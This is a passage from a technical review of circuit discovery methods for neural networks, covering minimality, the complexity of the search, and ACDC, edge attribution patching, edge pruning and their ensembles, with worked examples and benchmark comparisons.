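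The order in which a search tests components can affect which circuit it finds, even when the criterion is monotonic. In the model that needs either A or both B and C, a search that tests A first removes it and ends with {B, C}. A search that tests B first removes B, then C, and ends with {A}.

### Binary search

Binary search needs far fewer evaluations. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, use quasi-minimality to make circuit search tractable, and Hadad and colleagues credit them with the binary-search procedure. The algorithm lists the components and only removes blocks from the start of the list. The circuit is faithful with all the components in place and unfaithful with none. The algorithm first tries removing half the list. If the rest is faithful, it tries a longer block, and if not, a shorter one. Each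 test halves the range of possible block lengths, until the algorithm finds a block it can remove where also removing the next component makes the circuit unfaithful.

That component is the only one the algorithm shows to be essential. Suppose a model has 1,000 components and only A matters. If A is last in the list, the algorithm returns {A}. If A is first, every removal the algorithm tries includes A and fails, so it returns all 1,000 components. Both circuits are quasi-minimal. Adolfi and colleagues suggest using information such as weights and gradients to steer the search towards smaller circuits.

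The last column of this table applies each search to the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small.

| Search | Guarantee | Guarantee if the criterion is monotonic | Evaluations | For GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | Quasi-minimal | Quasi-minimal | About log₂ n | 15 |
| One greedy pass | Faithful | Subset-minimal | n | 32,491 |
| Repeated greedy passes | Locally minimal | Subset-minimal | Up to n(n + 1)/2 | Up to 528 million |

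### Searching for the smallest circuit

None of these searches guarantees the smallest circuit. Hadad and colleagues look for it using what they call blocking sets. If the criterion is monotonic, a blocking set is any group of components whose removal makes the full model unfaithful. Every faithful circuit must include at least one member of every blocking set, and any smallest group of components that meets this requirement is a smallest circuit.

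In the model that needs A or both B and C, the blocking sets are {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, B, C}. The smallest group with a member in each is {A}. The algorithm looks for blocking sets of one component, then two, then three, and after each step computes the smallest group with a member in every set found so far. No faithful circuit can be smaller than this group. If the group is itself faithful, it is a smallest circuit and the algorithm stops. Computing the group is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly, but modern solvers often work in practice.

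### What the searches found in small vision networks

Hadad and colleagues tested their methods on four vision networks. The components were neurons in the MNIST digit classifier and convolutional filters in the other three. They first ran the single greedy pass with two criteria. The sampled criterion compares the circuit with the model on a batch of three images. The certified criterion requires the circuit's output to stay within a set tolerance of the model's for every small change to those images. A verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's output, checks this.

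They then used the verifier to check how many of the sampled circuits would have met the certified criterion. Sizes and times are averages.

| Network | Components | Size (sampled) | Size (certified) | Time (sampled) | Time (certified) | Sampled circuits that met the certified criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 34 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 10 min | 19.2% |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 50 min | 46.5% |
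| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 17 min | 27.6% |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 3 min | 9.5% |

The sampled circuits were smaller by about one to three components on average, but most of them stopped matching the model after tiny changes to the images. When Hadad and colleagues made the permitted change five times larger for the digit network, the certified circuits grew to 28.8 of the 34 neurons, while the sampled circuits stayed at 12.6 and none met the criterion. A circuit is therefore smallest only for a particular range of inputs, and one that passes a check on a few images can be too small to match the model on a wider range.

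In a separate experiment, Hadad and colleagues compared the search algorithms on 50 digit images, requiring the circuit to stay close to the model under small changes to both the input and the ablated values. Binary search was the fastest but returned the largest circuits. The greedy pass took longer and returned smaller ones. The blocking-set search was the slowest, even though it ran on 14 parallel processes and only checked blocking sets of up to three neurons. No circuit was smaller than the lower bound given by the blocking sets, and in some runs the greedy circuit was exactly that size. If the criterion is monotonic, this proves that no smaller circuit satisfies it in those runs.

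In one case the search returned an empty circuit because the criterion held even with every component removed. Hadad and colleagues excluded it from their results.

The digit network has 6,579 groups of up to three neurons, while GPT-2 small has about 5.7 trillion groups of three edges. Verifiers are also limited on the largest models, so for language models these certified methods are still useful mainly for their definitions and proofs.

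### How hard the problem is

Adolfi and colleagues proved that much of this difficulty is unavoidable. They studied MLPs in which each neuron is a component, and asked for a circuit of at most u neurons that gives exactly the model's output on one input. This problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed circuit is easy, but unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find one in every network that has one. The problem is even harder if the circuit must match the model on all possible inputs, because checking a proposed circuit then requires showing that no input produces a mismatch.

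Finding the smallest circuit remains hard even when the network is shallow or the circuit is very small. A network of 1,000 neurons has about 8 trillion possible circuits of five neurons, and more than 100 times as many of six. Adolfi and colleagues' results make it unlikely that any algorithm can avoid this kind of growth in search time in general.

The smallest circuit is also hard to approximate. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can always come within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum, and none can get as close to it in percentage terms as the user likes. But finding a quasi-minimal circuit for a single input takes only polynomial time.

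They use these results to explain the mixed record of methods such as ACDC, which removes one component at a time. Because ACDC runs in polynomial time, it is unlikely to solve the hard problems, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which can contain many components that do nothing.

All these hardness results concern the worst case. Trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far points the other way. The single-input problem can also be rewritten as a satisfiability problem (finding values that make a logical formula true), for which good solvers exist. Adolfi and colleagues also require circuits to match the model's output exactly and leave approximate outputs to future work, whereas most circuit researchers accept some error.

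Some useful kinds of minimality may still be achievable despite these results. Adolfi and colleagues list as an open question how hard it is to find a subset-minimal circuit with no limit on its size. If the criterion is monotonic, one greedy pass finds such a circuit in n evaluations, although each evaluation may be slow.

A researcher who already has a small circuit can also test every group of components directly. A circuit with 15 components has 32,766 such groups, excluding the empty group and the whole circuit. Testing them all takes about as many evaluations as one greedy pass over the edges of GPT-2 small. The number of groups roughly doubles with each further component, so the test soon becomes infeasible.

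### Ties between circuits

A model can also have more than one smallest circuit. The two chains in the OR model are tied in this way.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to search completely. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. Then they ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that got every answer right. The full network is one of these and contains all the others, so the 85 are not all minimal. But they report that they could not use sparsity to single out one explanation in their experiments.

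They also tried to interpret each circuit by assigning every neuron a logic gate that fitted its activations. Each circuit allowed 535.8 assignments on average, giving 45,543 explanations for one small network. Most were incompatible with one another because they described different algorithms or placed the same algorithm in different neurons.

As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. These are undercounts, since the researchers tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the components. They also trained a larger MLP to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

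Fewer circuits would probably pass a stricter test. Méloux and colleagues required only the right answer, so a circuit could qualify even if its logits were far from the model's or it responded differently to ablations. Training a network on several logic gates at once, up to four, reduced the number of explanations. Language models learn far more than four tasks, so the toy results may overstate the problem for them. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may not arise in larger models, but argue that this would have to be demonstrated.

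Choosing the circuit with the fewest edges would break the tie, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that a single extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation. A circuit's size also doesn't show how much the model relies on it. If one chain in the OR model had four heads instead of three, the rule would exclude the longer chain, even though the model runs both.

The count also depends on how the researcher divides the model. In Hadad and colleagues' six-component network, {v₁} is smaller than {v₂, v₄}. If the researcher treats v₂ and v₄ as one node, that node outputs x₂ by itself, and the two circuits each have one component.

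Whether we need to choose between tied circuits depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a model's behaviour may be content with any circuit that works.

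## How discovery methods control circuit size

The searches in the previous section start from a fixed criterion for faithfulness and remove whatever it allows. With most methods used on language models, the researcher instead sets either a threshold, a number of edges or a target sparsity, and then measures how faithful the resulting circuit is. The best-known of these methods are ACDC, edge attribution patching and edge pruning. All three take pairs of clean and corrupted prompts and use interchange ablation for the edges they leave out.

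### ACDC

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery, 2023) automates a procedure that researchers had been following by hand, in which they start at the model's output and trace the important connections backwards. Besides the prompts, it needs a graph of the model and a threshold τ. It starts with the full model as its circuit and visits the nodes in order from output to input. At each node it tests the incoming edges one at a time, and removes an edge e from the current circuit C if

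KL(M‖C∖{e}) − KL(M‖C) < τ

where KL(M‖C) is the KL divergence between the outputs of the full model and the circuit, averaged over the prompts. If the rise is τ or more, the edge stays. ACDC tests each edge once and then stops.

Working backwards from the output avoids some decisions about which edges to keep. Once a node has lost all its outgoing edges, nothing it computes can reach the output, so all its incoming edges are removed too.

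A higher threshold τ usually gives a smaller circuit, but researchers cannot calculate the size in advance. For the IOI task, Conmy and colleagues found a circuit with nine heads at τ = 0.0575. At τ = 0.00398, on a graph that also separated queries, keys and values, ACDC kept 443 edges. A threshold that suits one task may not suit another. For a circuit that continues repeated sequences in a two-layer model, they used τ = 0.5623. A researcher who wants a circuit of a particular size therefore has to try several thresholds, running ACDC again for each.

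### A small τ does not guarantee a faithful circuit

The threshold limits the damage done by each removal, but not the total. Suppose that ACDC removes r edges, and call the successive circuits C₀, C₁, …, C_r, where C₀ is the full model and C_r is the final circuit. Edges that ACDC tests and keeps don't change the circuit, so they add nothing. The final KL divergence is then the starting value plus all the steps:

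KL(M‖C_r) = KL(M‖C₀) + Σ [ KL(M‖C_i) − KL(M‖C_{i−1}) ] < r · τ

The starting value is 0 because the full model matches itself, and each of the r steps adds less than τ, so the final value is less than rτ. The rule guarantees no tighter bound, and r is usually large.

Two circuits that Conmy and colleagues found in a four-layer model show how weak the guarantee is. The model has 1,377 edges and completes Python documentation (the Docstring task).

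| τ | Edges kept | Edges removed (r) | Upper limit (r · τ) | Measured KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 258 | 1,119 | 5.6 | 0.33 |
| 0.095 | 34 | 1,343 | 128 | 1.2 |

The measured values are far below the limits because many removals barely raise the KL divergence and some lower it. But they are still 66 and 13 times the threshold. The 34-edge circuit has an average logit difference of −1.7, compared with 0.48 for the full model, so it favours a wrong answer even though no single removal raised the KL divergence by 0.095 or more.

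To guarantee a KL divergence below 0.1 on GPT-2 small, τ would have to be about 0.1/32,491, or three millionths. The τ that left 443 edges was more than a thousand times higher.

A researcher could instead cap the total KL divergence, which would turn ACDC into the single greedy pass described in the previous section and make the resulting circuit faithful by definition. But with a cap of 0.1, the pass could remove an edge that adds 0.09 just because it came early in the order, leaving only 0.01 for all other removals. ACDC's threshold prevents this by applying the same limit to the increase from each removal, at every stage.

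### Why the order matters

ACDC tests each edge only once, against the circuit as it stands, so it can keep an edge that later removals make useless. Suppose a node w receives clean information through ten edges and passes it to the output through one. Removing the outgoing edge would raise the KL divergence by 0.10, so at τ = 0.02 ACDC keeps it. ACDC then tests the ten incoming edges. If each removal adds 0.01, ACDC removes all ten, and the divergence rises by 0.10, as much as if it had removed the outgoing edge. The outgoing edge stays in the circuit, although it now carries only corrupted information and removing it would change nothing.

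The circuit in this example is not locally minimal, even by ACDC's own rule. Conmy and colleagues removed similar leftover edges from their IOI circuit by deleting every edge that was not on a path from the input. This makes the circuit smaller but can't restore the lost information.

Deleting disconnected edges doesn't remove every unnecessary edge. As in the earlier example of a single greedy pass, ACDC may keep an edge only because it suppresses a harmful component, and then remove the harmful component's edge. The first edge no longer does anything, but it stays in the circuit if it still lies on a path from the input to the output.

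Conmy and colleagues treat the order in which ACDC tests a node's incoming edges as a choice for the researcher. By default, they went from later to earlier layers and from higher- to lower-numbered heads. For the repeated-sequence task, they reversed the order of the heads because this gave better results.

For a search with a fixed criterion, Hadad and colleagues prove only that a single pass visits a quasi-minimal circuit at some point, not that it ends on one. Rerunning ACDC on its own output until it removes nothing more would make the circuit locally minimal by the τ rule. However, each further removal could add almost τ to the KL divergence, so the circuit might become less faithful.

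Replacing KL divergence with logit difference can make the order of removal matter even more. Conmy and colleagues tried a rule that compares how far the circuit's score is from the full model's before and after each removal. Removing a helpful component widens this gap when the circuit scores below the model, so the component tends to stay, but narrows it when the circuit scores above the model, so the rule removes the component. In one IOI run with an early version of ACDC that maximised logit difference, the score ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, falling on both sides of the full model's score.

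### Edge attribution patching

ACDC tests each edge with a separate run of the model, so the number of runs grows with the number of edges, which is roughly the square of the number of nodes. For GPT-2 small, that is more than 32,000 runs. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate. They overstate the compute ACDC needs when they write that it grows exponentially with the number of nodes.

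Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the task score L changes as an activation changes. The estimated effect of corrupting an edge is

ΔL ≈ (e_corr − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e_clean

where e_clean and e_corr are the vectors that the edge carries on the clean and corrupted prompts. Suppose that e_clean is (2, 0), e_corr is (0, 1) and the gradient is (0.5, −0.1). The estimate is −2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.1) = −1.1, so corrupting this edge should lower the logit difference by about 1.1.

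A run on the corrupted prompt gives e_corr, a run on the clean prompt gives e_clean, and one backward pass gives the gradients for all the edges. One pass is enough because a node's input is the sum of the values on its incoming edges. Adding the same small amount to any of those edges changes the input equally, so they all share one gradient.

EAP averages the scores over the prompt pairs, ranks the edges by absolute score and keeps the top k. The researcher therefore sets the size directly, and a single set of scores gives a circuit of every size. These circuits are nested, so the top 200 edges include all of the top 100. ACDC's circuits at two thresholds may not be nested, because removing one more edge early in a run can change which edges ACDC removes later.

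Ranking edges by absolute score keeps those that make the right answer less likely as well as those that make it more likely. In the IOI task, corrupting edges from the name movers mostly reduces the logit difference, while corrupting edges from the negative name movers mostly increases it. Both groups have scores well away from zero. Edges from S-inhibition heads and duplicate token heads have scores centred on zero, so a strict threshold can remove many of these edges.

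KL divergence can't serve as the metric for EAP because every edge would get a score of 0. EAP takes the gradient from the unablated model on the clean prompt, where the KL divergence is 0. KL divergence is never negative, so this is its minimum, and the gradient there is zero. Syed and colleagues used task scores such as logit difference instead.

EAP doesn't guarantee minimality, or even faithfulness, because it never runs the circuit it returns. It estimates each edge's effect with the rest of the model intact, but most of the model is missing when the circuit runs.

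### How accurate the scores are

Syed and colleagues checked EAP's estimates on the Docstring model, which is small enough to patch every edge in turn. The estimates correlated weakly with the true effects, with an R² of 0.27 (1 would be a perfect linear fit). They concluded from the best-fit line's slope of 0.531 that EAP makes edges look about twice as important as they are.

The slope doesn't really support this conclusion. An R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations, so that ratio is about 1.02 here. The estimates and the true effects therefore vary by nearly the same amount. The slope is low because the estimates are noisy, and it would be about 0.5 even without general exaggeration.

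Some edges get exaggerated scores. Syed and colleagues gradually moved the activation for several of these outliers from its clean value to its corrupted one. The score changed quickly at first and then levelled off or reversed, so a straight line from the clean end overshot. The outliers all came from the model's embeddings. Syed and colleagues suggest that a blend of two embeddings is an unusual input for the model, which may explain the curve.

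*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* attributes EAP's success more to its ranking of the edges than to their exact scores. A top-k cut uses only the ranking, but an R² calculated from the scores doesn't measure how good that ranking is, particularly near the cut, where a small error determines whether an edge is included.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient can also be zero for an edge that matters. Suppose that as an activation moves from its corrupted value (0) to its clean value (1), the task score rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first half of the change and then stays flat. Corrupting the activation lowers the task score by 1, but EAP measures the gradient at the clean value, where it is zero, and so gives the edge an attribution score of 0.

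Hanna and colleagues addressed this in 2024 by averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input. Their method is called EAP-IG, for integrated gradients. An edge from u to v has the score

(z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′))/∂z_v, for k = 1 to m

Here z_u and z′_u are the clean and corrupted outputs of node u, and z and z′ are the clean and corrupted token embeddings. L is now a loss (the task score with its sign reversed), so an edge with a positive score helps. In ∂z_v, z_v is the input of node v.

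In the example above, with five steps, the task score's gradient is 2 at the first two points and 0 at the other three. Averaging these gives an estimated drop of 0.8, much closer to the true value of 1. The example changes a single activation directly, whereas EAP-IG blends the embeddings and computes the activations from them. Hanna and colleagues also chose m = 5, which makes EAP-IG up to five times slower than EAP but still very fast.

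Averaging the gradients over the five points makes KL divergence usable again. Its gradient is still zero at the last point, which is the clean input, but is non-zero at the four blended inputs.

They also changed how they choose edges. A plain top-k cut can include an edge from a head that has no incoming edges in the circuit, which is useless because the head receives only corrupted information. Their greedy selection starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-ranked edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. They then delete every node that has no incoming or no outgoing edges, and repeat until no such nodes remain.

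The final circuit can therefore have fewer edges than the researcher asked for. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges lost all their edges. Of 1,000 edges, 807 remained with EAP, 916 with EAP-IG, and 970 with EAP-IG using KL divergence. Unlike EAP, the other methods gave a high score to the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP layer, which the model needs for this task.

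Hanna and colleagues then tested whether EAP-IG works because its scores are more accurate, by comparing them with the true patching effects for six tasks on GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's correlation with the true effects was above 0.8 on every task and always higher than EAP's. But its total error wasn't consistently smaller than EAP's, and its ranking of all the edges was further from the true ranking than EAP's was.

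Most of those edges have almost no effect, so their order hardly matters. When Hanna and colleagues compared only the top of each list, EAP-IG generally agreed better with the true ranking up to about 50 edges, but not beyond. They conclude that EAP-IG correctly identifies the few edges that affect performance most. This explains its advantage in small circuits better than it explains its advantage in circuits of several hundred edges.

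### Edge pruning

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, turned the search into a training problem. They freeze the model's weights and give each edge a mask, z, between 0 and 1. The input to node i is then

Σ [ z_ji · y_j + (1 − z_ji) · ỹ_j ]

where the sum runs over all earlier nodes j, and y_j and ỹ_j are the outputs of j in the current run and on the corrupted prompt. This is the same formula that Hanna and colleagues use to run a circuit, except that an edge can now be partly open. A mask of 0.7 passes on 70% of the current activation and 30% of the corrupted one. Since the output changes smoothly with the masks, gradient descent can adjust them all together.

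An ordinary transformer keeps only the running total of its nodes' outputs, but here each node needs its own mixture. The model therefore has to store every earlier output separately, which takes much more memory.

The masks should end up at 0 or 1. To encourage this, edge pruning draws each mask at random during training from a hard concrete distribution, which has one trainable number, log α, for each edge:

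1. Draw u at random between 0 and 1.
2. Compute s = σ( ⅔ · log(u/(1 − u)) + log α ), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
3. Stretch s to the range from −0.1 to 1.1.
4. Replace values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1.

Stretching and clipping let a mask equal exactly 0 or 1. When log α is 0, the probability that the mask is exactly 0 is below 3%. If training lowers log α to −3, that probability rises to about 71%. The expected number of open edges changes smoothly with log α, so gradient descent can reduce it, unlike a simple count of open edges.

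The training loss is the KL divergence from the full model plus a penalty on size:

λ₁ · (t − s) + λ₂ · (t − s)²

In this formula, s is the current sparsity and t is the target. Training adjusts the masks to minimise the loss while adjusting λ₁ and λ₂ to increase it. As long as the circuit is too large, λ₁ grows, which adds pressure to remove edges. Bhaskar and colleagues raise t gradually from 0 during training. Runs usually settle slightly below the target, so t influences the circuit's size without fixing it. To get very small circuits, they therefore recommend setting t above 1, which the sparsity can never reach.

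Training with edge masks alone tended to stop at circuits that were too large, so Bhaskar and colleagues added a mask for each node. An edge is open only if its own mask and its source node's mask are both open, so closing one node mask removes all of that node's outgoing edges at once. The size penalty covers only the edge masks, but node masks can only make the circuit smaller because they can't reopen an edge.

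At the end of training, mask values above a cut-off such as 0.5 become 1 and the rest become 0. An edge that was 60% open becomes fully open, so the rounded circuit may behave a little differently from the trained one.

Edge pruning differs from the earlier methods mainly in that it chooses edges jointly. EAP scores each edge as if all the others will stay. ACDC accounts for the edges it has already removed but can't restore them. Edge pruning adjusts each mask in response to the current state of all the others, so a nearly closed edge can reopen if other removals make it useful. This still doesn't guarantee a locally minimal circuit, because training can settle on a poor solution and the method doesn't test the edges of the rounded circuit one by one.

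Bhaskar and colleagues timed the methods on the IOI task with GPT-2 small, on one GPU and at a sparsity of about 96.6%.

| Method | What the researcher sets | New run for each size? | 200 examples | 400 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Threshold τ | Yes | 5.2 hours | 11.3 hours | Not run |
| EAP | Number of edges, k | No | 21 seconds | 43 seconds | 3.4 hours |
| Edge pruning | Target sparsity, t | Yes | 46 minutes | 49 minutes | 51 minutes |

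Edge pruning takes nearly the same time in each column because Bhaskar and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed. They also ran it on CodeLlama-13B, using 32 GPUs. That model has 3.9 million edges, so ACDC would have needed 3.9 million tests. One of the circuits they found has 1,041 edges.

### Combining scores

Since 2025, much of the work has aimed to improve these methods rather than replace them. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) divides discovery into two stages, scoring the edges and then selecting a circuit from the scores. The competition used the MIB benchmark, which tests circuits at nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model. Entrants could submit a circuit for each size or a single list of scores, from which the organisers took the top edges.

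The simplest ensemble in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) averages each edge's scores from EAP, EAP-IG and a variant of EAP-IG that blends activations instead of embeddings. At a given circuit size, averaging favours edges that score fairly highly on all three methods. For example, an edge with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 (mean 0.47) ranks above one with scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 (mean 0.37). Taking the maximum would reverse the order. Mondorf and colleagues also tried the maximum, the minimum and a weighted average, and found that the plain mean worked best.

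Their second ensemble runs edge pruning from a warm start. They rank the edges in each layer by absolute EAP-IG score and convert the ranks into starting values for log α, so that highly ranked edges begin with a high chance of being open. The starting sparsity is 90% or 95%. Training then runs for 1,000 steps and can change the initial ranking.

Mondorf and colleagues turn the final masks back into scores instead of rounding them, so one run gives circuits of every size. The masks have no sign, so they don't indicate whether an edge helps or hurts the right answer. The authors recover the sign from either the original EAP-IG score or the gradient of a metric with respect to the mask, choosing between the two separately for each model and task.

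Mondorf and colleagues' hybrid ensemble averages the three attribution scores with the scores from warm-started edge pruning. Adding signs makes the scores easier to combine but doesn't put them on the same scale, so an equal average can still give one method more influence than another. They acknowledge that equal weighting is naive. The hybrid had the best benchmark averages of their three entries, but they tested it on only three model-task combinations.

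### Selecting edges from the scores

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept the EAP-IG scores but made three changes to how edges are selected. First, they looked for unstable edges by scoring the edges on bootstrapped datasets, which are drawn at random from the original examples with repeats allowed. Over ten draws, the scores of 9.1% of edges changed sign at least once in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, compared with 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions.

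Some methods keep an edge only if a 95% confidence interval around its mean score excludes zero. For a circuit of a given size, this replaces edges that have large but erratic scores with edges that have more consistent ones.

The filter is probably more lenient than "95%" suggests. Nikankin and colleagues divide the standard deviation of the ten bootstrap scores by √10. The usual interval omits this division because the spread of bootstrap scores already estimates the uncertainty in the score. Their interval is therefore about a third as wide as the usual one, and more bootstrap draws would narrow it further without any new data.

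Their second change sets a minimum share of helpful edges, because ranking by absolute score can fill a small circuit with strong edges that work against the right answer. With a share of 0.6 and a budget of 100 edges, the method first takes the 60 edges with the highest positive scores, and then the 40 remaining edges with the largest absolute scores. Weaker positive edges therefore replace some strongly negative ones. The best share varied between models and tasks, so the researcher has to tune it for each combination.

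The third change replaces greedy selection with integer programming, which finds the set of edges with the highest total score within the budget. The circuit must include the input and the output, and every other node in it must have at least one incoming and one outgoing edge.

A small example shows what this can change. Suppose that the input connects to the output through node A or node B:

| Edge | Score |
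|---|---|
| Input to A | 1 |
| A to output | 5 |
| Input to B | 10 |
| B to output | 4 |

With a budget of two edges, greedy selection starts at the output and takes the edges with scores of 5 and 4. Neither A nor B then has an input, so both are deleted and the circuit is empty. Integer programming chooses the path through B, which has a total score of 14.

In early experiments, integer programming reached much higher total scores than greedy selection, but the circuits were not much more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues infer that the EAP-IG scores still don't closely match the edges' true importance. More accurate scores might not be enough, though, because summing them works only if the effects of edges are additive. If two edges do the same job, or matter only together, their separate scores don't give their joint effect. The circuit with the highest total score is therefore not necessarily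 the most faithful circuit of that size. Finding it also takes a lot of computation as the number of edges grows.

### A loose cut before a precise search

Another way to combine methods is to narrow the search with a fast one before running a slow one. In 2023, Syed and colleagues suggested running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges. On the Docstring task, this combination recovered the known circuit better than EAP alone.

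Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, did the same with edge pruning. They set EAP's threshold low enough to keep edges with modest scores, then used edge pruning to select the final circuit. At 94% sparsity on the IOI task, the combination took 1,579 seconds, compared with 2,921 for edge pruning alone. The KL divergence was almost the same, at 0.188 for the combination and 0.190 for edge pruning alone.

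At this size, the resulting circuit keeps all four S-inhibition heads, while EAP alone loses some of them. These heads have low individual scores because they act through the name movers. Gu and colleagues attribute their retention to the loose first cut, but they compare the circuit's heads only with those in EAP's circuit, so edge pruning on its own might have kept all four too.

It is also unclear whether the first cut is final. Gu and colleagues write in the main text that edge pruning works within the edges that EAP leaves, but in the appendix they describe converting EAP's scores into starting values for the masks. If the scores only set the starting values, a rejected edge could return, and the method would be close to Mondorf and colleagues' warm start. An edge that EAP wrongly scores near zero cannot return if the cut is final. Gu and colleagues tested one task on one model and did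 not tune the threshold.

### Masks on neurons

Edge pruning treats an MLP layer as a single node, so a circuit that needs only a few of its neurons has to include them all. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) puts masks on whole attention and MLP blocks, single heads, and single neurons at the same time. As in edge pruning, each mask blends a clean activation with a corrupted one and follows the hard concrete distribution. Closing a block's mask also removes everything inside the block.

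The researcher sets a penalty weight, λ, instead of a target size. A higher λ prioritizes removing nodes more and matching the model less, and this balance determines the circuit's size. On the IOI task, the method removed half of GPT-2 small's MLP blocks, 76% of its heads, and most of its neurons. The edge pruning circuit in the same comparison left out 43% of the heads and no MLP blocks.

The method has no edge masks, so it keeps all the connections between the remaining nodes, and a circuit with few neurons can still have many edges. The new circuit was also less faithful in this comparison, with a KL divergence of 0.466 compared with 0.169 for edge pruning. Part of the reason may be the training loss, which rewards a clear preference for the right answer as well as a match with the model. The new circuit's logit difference was 5.01, compared with 3.62 for edge pruning.

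Leaving out edge masks saves memory. Haider and colleagues report that their method uses at most a third as much memory as earlier methods, and they ran it on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with a single GPU.

### Different circuits of the same size

Even with the method and size fixed, the circuit can change from run to run. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tests this with 30 random seeds per task and 100 discovery prompts per seed. The researchers extracted circuits with the same number of edges as a reference circuit and compared circuits from the same method.

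Choosing the most faithful of the discovered circuits can mean discarding one that performs better on held-out data. In one group of pairs where this happened, found by the mask-learning method Edge-SP under zero ablation, the more faithful circuit's held-out performance was an average of 11.75 percentage points lower.

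## Comparing methods by circuit recovery and by faithfulness at each size

None of the methods in the previous section guarantees a small, faithful circuit, so researchers have to compare them by experiment. Early comparisons measured how much of a circuit found by hand a method recovers. Later ones mostly measure how faithful a method's circuits are at each size. The two approaches can rank the same methods differently.

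### Recovering hand-found circuits

To measure recovery, researchers take a published circuit as the right answer (the reference circuit) and check every edge of the model against it. Two rates summarise the result:

true-positive rate = reference edges that the method kept / all reference edges

false-positive rate = other edges that the method kept / all other edges in the model

Conmy and colleagues tried this on the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. One ACDC run kept 68 edges, all among the 262 in the reference circuit, so its true-positive rate was 26% and its false-positive rate was 0.

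A different threshold would give a different circuit and a different pair of rates. Plotting the pairs for a range of thresholds gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which starts near the empty circuit and ends at the full model. The area under the curve is 1 if the method separates the reference edges from the rest perfectly, and about 0.5 if it ranks the edges at random.

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two older pruning methods that they adapted to circuits. Subnetwork probing learns a mask for each node, and HISP (head importance score for pruning) ranks nodes by a gradient-based score similar to EAP's. Three of the five tasks used language models, and the other two used small transformers compiled from programs. The table gives the areas measured with interchange ablation, first using KL divergence and then using each task's own score. KL divergence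 doesn't apply to the two programs because their outputs aren't probabilities.

| Task | Metric | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| IOI | Task score | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| Greater-Than | KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Greater-Than | Task score | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
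| Docstring | Task score | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |
| Program: proportions | Task score | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 |
| Program: reversing a list | Task score | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 |

ACDC had the largest area on all three language tasks with KL divergence, but it kept a clear lead only on Docstring with the task score. Conmy and colleagues prefer KL divergence partly because a search for a high task score can overshoot. Some of their IOI circuits reached a logit difference above 15, more than three times the full model's. They also write that ACDC did best on the list-reversing program, although HISP was well ahead in their own figures.

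An area of 0.200 does not necessarily mean that a method is worse than guessing, because Conmy and colleagues joined the points on each curve in the most pessimistic way, assuming that the true-positive rate stays flat until the next circuit. A method would score 0.2 if it found a fifth of the reference circuit without any mistakes and otherwise returned only the full model.

Syed and colleagues ran the same kind of test for EAP on the three language tasks. EAP had a larger area under the curve than ACDC on two of them, and ACDC with KL divergence did better on the third. On IOI, only six edges outside the reference circuit had absolute attribution scores above 0.25. Syed and colleagues conclude that EAP outperforms all earlier methods, but they didn't rerun subnetwork probing or HISP. They rely on earlier results in which ACDC beat both, but it did so consistently only with KL divergence.

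The area under the curve also gives a lot of weight to circuits too large to be useful. The IOI reference has 1,041 edges, so about 31,900 of the model's edges lie outside it. At a false-positive rate of 10%, a circuit includes about 3,200 of these wrong edges, three times as many edges as the reference contains. The part of the curve below 10% can contribute at most 0.10 to the area, so at least 0.77 of ACDC's 0.869 comes from circuits with higher false-positive rates.

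### How reliable the references are

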